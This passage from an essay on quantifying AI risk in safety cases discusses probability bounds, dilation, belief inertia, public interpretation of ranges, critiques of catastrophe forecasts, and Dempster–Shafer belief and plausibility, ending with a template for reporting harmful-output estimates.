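A range is also an imperfect measure of how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. Wide bounds in a safety case could likewise mean that testers ran few tests, or that they ran many and got conflicting results. More tests of the same kind may help if there were too few, but if the results conflict, testers need to investigate why.

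### When learning a fact widens the bounds

New evidence can also widen a range whatever that evidence turns out to be, which looks like a serious fault. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect in 1993 under the name dilation. Two tosses of a fair coin are enough to produce it if nobody knows how the tosses are related.

1. Each toss has exactly a 50% chance of landing heads. Perhaps the tosses are independent, perhaps the second always copies the first, or perhaps it always does the opposite.
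2. Let *r* be the probability that both land heads. Given step 1, *r* can be anything from 0 to 0.5.
3. If the first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the second is *r*/0.5, or 2*r*. This can be anything from 0 to 1.
4. If the first toss lands tails, the chance of heads on the second is (0.5 − *r*)/0.5, or 1 − 2*r*. This can also be anything from 0 to 1.

Before the first toss, the assessor knows that the second toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. After seeing the first toss, she can only bound that chance between 0% and 100%, and she knew in advance that this would happen.

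The same thing can happen with an AI evaluation of uncertain relevance. Suppose that, among models of some kind, 1% have a serious hidden fault and half pass a new evaluation, but nobody knows whether faulty models pass more or less often than sound ones. Before the evaluation, the probability that a model has the fault is 1%. If the model passes, the probability lies between 0, if no faulty models pass, and 2%, if they all do. The bounds are the same if the model fails.

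A regulator who requires the worst case to be below 1.5% would approve the model before the evaluation and reject it afterwards, whatever the result, so the developer has a reason to skip the evaluation. Elga notes in his erratum that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. By contrast, I. J. Good proved that someone with precise probabilities never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding.

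Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, trace dilation to a relation that the model leaves unspecified, which in the coin example is the relation between the tosses. For any value of *r*, the first toss affects the second in a definite way, and the chances of heads on the second toss after each possible first result average 50%. A prior that gives a high chance of heads after one result therefore gives a low chance after the other. This makes the set of priors after heads different from the set after tails, even though both sets have the same bounds.

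Analysts also cannot simply require bounds that never dilate. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that anyone who requires this and accepts that fair coins exist has to give up all but trivial lower and upper probabilities.

Other updating rules have different problems. Gong and Meng use Andrew Gelman's example, in which the greatest boxer fights the greatest wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that either the boxer won and the coin landed heads, or the wrestler won and it landed tails. Updating every prior by Bayes' theorem widens the chance of heads from 50% to anything between 0% and 100%. Dempster's rule, from Dempster–Shafer theory, keeps it at 50%, but also sets the boxer's chance of having won at exactly 50%, although nobody knew anything about the fighters' chances.

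Dilation therefore fairly describes what the assessor doesn't know, but it makes the worst-case rule awkward to apply after every test. The regulator could instead choose a policy before the evaluation. If she approved every model regardless of the result, 1% of the approved models would be faulty under every admissible prior. Elga would ask why the regulator should keep to that policy once she has the result.

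A better remedy is to find out how the evaluation relates to the fault. If the developer can justify believing that faulty models are no more likely to pass than sound ones, a pass gives bounds of 0 and 1%, and a fail gives bounds of 1% and 2%. The regulator can then approve a model that passes, and the developer no longer has a reason to avoid the test.

### Bounds that exclude nothing, and sets that suit the analyst

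Vacuous bounds don't help a decision-maker, and as the reactor example showed, an assessor who starts with them can't narrow them by testing, which philosophers call belief inertia.

Walley replies, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that vacuous models are trivial and suit only complete ignorance. Evidence can still narrow a nearly vacuous range of priors. If a system's test record is 100 times as likely when the system is safe as when it is unsafe, a range from 1% to 99% for the probability that it is safe becomes about 50% to 99.99%. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that belief inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise beliefs. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, sees a wider problem for people who want a set of priors to include every one compatible with the evidence.

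The reply works only if the assessor can justify leaving out the extremes. If the range had started at 0.1% instead of 1%, its lower end after the same evidence would be 9% instead of 50%. Most assessors would struggle to say why they had excluded 0.1% but not 1%. When they can't, a precise prior doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends just as much on which prior they choose.

This also means that an analyst can tune the set to get a desired result. In the reactor example, the lowest confidence after the same 4,602 clean demands ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the set. Reporting bounds doesn't prevent this, but it makes the tuning easier to challenge. A critic who thinks the set is too narrow can name a prior that the analyst left out and calculate its posterior. If the result lies outside the bounds, the analyst has to explain why that prior is unreasonable. If the analyst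 had used a single prior, the critic's alternative would show only that the two of them disagree.

### How readers respond to ranges

A developer could quote only the lower end of a range and an opponent only the upper end. For the machine from the previous section, the developer would tell the public to expect no accidents and the opponent would tell them to expect almost one. People can also quote a full distribution selectively. When Rasmussen cited Apostolakis and Mosleh's results to Congress, he gave only the 95th percentile.

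People also interpret single numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself optimistic because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which bewildered experts.

Experiments suggest that people still trust a source that gives a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words instead of numbers. The figures were published facts, so the results may not apply to forecasts of disaster,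 and people can trust a figure without making a good decision with it.

Verbal grades do worse. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public interprets the terms that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for probabilities. People gave the terms probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing a numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the panel's. This supports the earlier suggestion that AI developers state which probabilities a grade such as "very low" covers. The developer still has to justify the range, and if the evidence supports only a much wider one, the grade was too precise.

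### Distributions, and forecasts without a track record

Statisticians often recommend publishing the full posterior distribution. Readers can then calculate whatever they need, such as the mean for expected harm or the chance of surviving a year without a failure. This is probably the best single thing to publish when there is plenty of data, but when no failures have been observed, the distribution depends on the prior just as a point estimate does. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects that using a distribution means assuming a structure, such as a uniform or bell-shaped curve, that analysts can rarely justify.

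Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject some probabilities entirely. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by counting similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or using personal judgement. No past event resembles human extinction caused by AI, and there is no reliable theory of it like the one astronomers partly use for asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Among specialists in forecasting, the 75th percentile was only 1%.

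A good track record on other questions doesn't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score under a common scoring rule. If both forecast the same events, their scores would differ only on those with a true probability below 1%, so about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, though that is still far more than anyone has made.

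They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such forecasts. Their argument supports a low number no more than a high one, because an unreliable estimate is not evidence that the risk is small. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. A decision-maker with wide bounds would look for much the same policies, but she would also ask whether they are adequate if the risk is high.

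The argument applies to some claims in safety cases better than others. Testers can count the harmful outputs of a language model, and Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts within months. Neither check is possible for a claim that catastrophic misalignment is very unlikely. For such claims, the reasoning and evidence matter more than the number, and the AI as Normal Technology essay asks forecasters to publish both.

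### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn agrees that single probabilities are a poor way to describe AI catastrophe, but wants to replace them with two other numbers from Dempster–Shafer theory, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. The gap of 3/6 represents ignorance about the hidden sides. Lohn gives 1/3 as a reasonable probability, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

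Other probabilities are just as reasonable. If each hidden side has an even chance of being a star, the answer is 5/12, or 42%. If you put a uniform prior on the share of stars and update it on the three sides you have seen, you get 11/30, or 37%. All three lie between 1/6 and 4/6, and those limits hold whatever is on the hidden sides. In this example, belief and plausibility are probability bounds.

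For AI risk, Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. He takes the probability of catastrophe to be the first divided by the sum of the first two. He then considers a study in which a group concerned about AI gave a probability of catastrophe of 0.25, while a sceptical group gave 0.001. The same 0.25 could come with very different levels of ignorance, because the calculation leaves ignorance out.

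| Reading of 0.25 | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing left to learn | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Almost nothing known | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert with the first view has strong evidence that catastrophe probably won't happen, while an expert with the second has hardly any evidence either way. A policymaker should want to know which one she is talking to, because research could change the second expert's mind much more easily. Lohn also shows that the two groups could have had the same belief, 0.0005, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

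Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, especially after an analyst combines conflicting sources. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to there being no catastrophe, Dempster's rule puts belief and plausibility both at 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure. Ronald Yager's rule, which counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If the experts' remaining confidence is ignorance instead, both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%.

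The 4.2% also depends on an unstated prior. It is the correct Bayesian answer if the experts have independent evidence and both started from even odds. If both had started at 10%, their combined probability would be 28%, because each expert's evidence would have raised the probability. If they had only read the same articles, their evidence would not be independent, and a rule that Lohn recommends for such cases would give about 17%. An analyst who uses belief and plausibility therefore still has to decide what prior the experts started from and how their evidence is related.

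Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts may be worse at judging belief and plausibility than probability because they have had less practice. His most useful proposal doesn't depend on any of the rules. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A safety case could include answers to both questions in words before any number.

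### What to print next to the number

A developer can publish a central estimate together with the bounds. The central estimate helps readers compare expected harm, and the bounds show how much the estimate depends on the prior. The table is a short report on the language model that produced no harmful outputs in 10,000 runs, for an assessor who is 90% sure that the rate of harmful outputs is at most 1 in a million.

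| Part of the report | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Central estimate | About 50 harmful outputs in 100 million ordinary uses |
| Bounds on that estimate | 0 to about 490 |
| Admissible priors | Every prior that gives 90% probability to a rate of at most 1 in a million |
| Justification | The evidence for the 90%, with the date when the assessor recorded it |
| Assumption that moves the result most | No one attacks the model; if up to 1 in 1,000 uses are attacks with an unknown success rate, the upper bound is about 100,000 |

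The central estimate depends on a choice of prior, which the report should state. The prior used here spreads the 90% evenly over rates up to 1 in a million and the other 10% evenly over higher rates. Spreading the 10% evenly on a logarithmic scale would have given an estimate of about 130 instead of 50. Both estimates are within the bounds, and there is no special reason to treat either as the centre.

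The justification is the hardest part to write. Readers need to know whether the 90% comes from an earlier version's record or from expert judgement and, if from experts, who they were and what evidence they had seen.

To find the assumption for the last row, the developer relaxes the assumptions behind the test one at a time, and then together where they might fail for the same reason. Treating the 10,000 prompts as only 100 independent scenarios would raise the upper bound to about 39,000, but allowing for attacks matters even more. Readers will often repeat only one line of such a report, so the developer should put the condition in the same sentence as the figures: about 50 harmful outputs, and at most 490, if nobody attacks the model.
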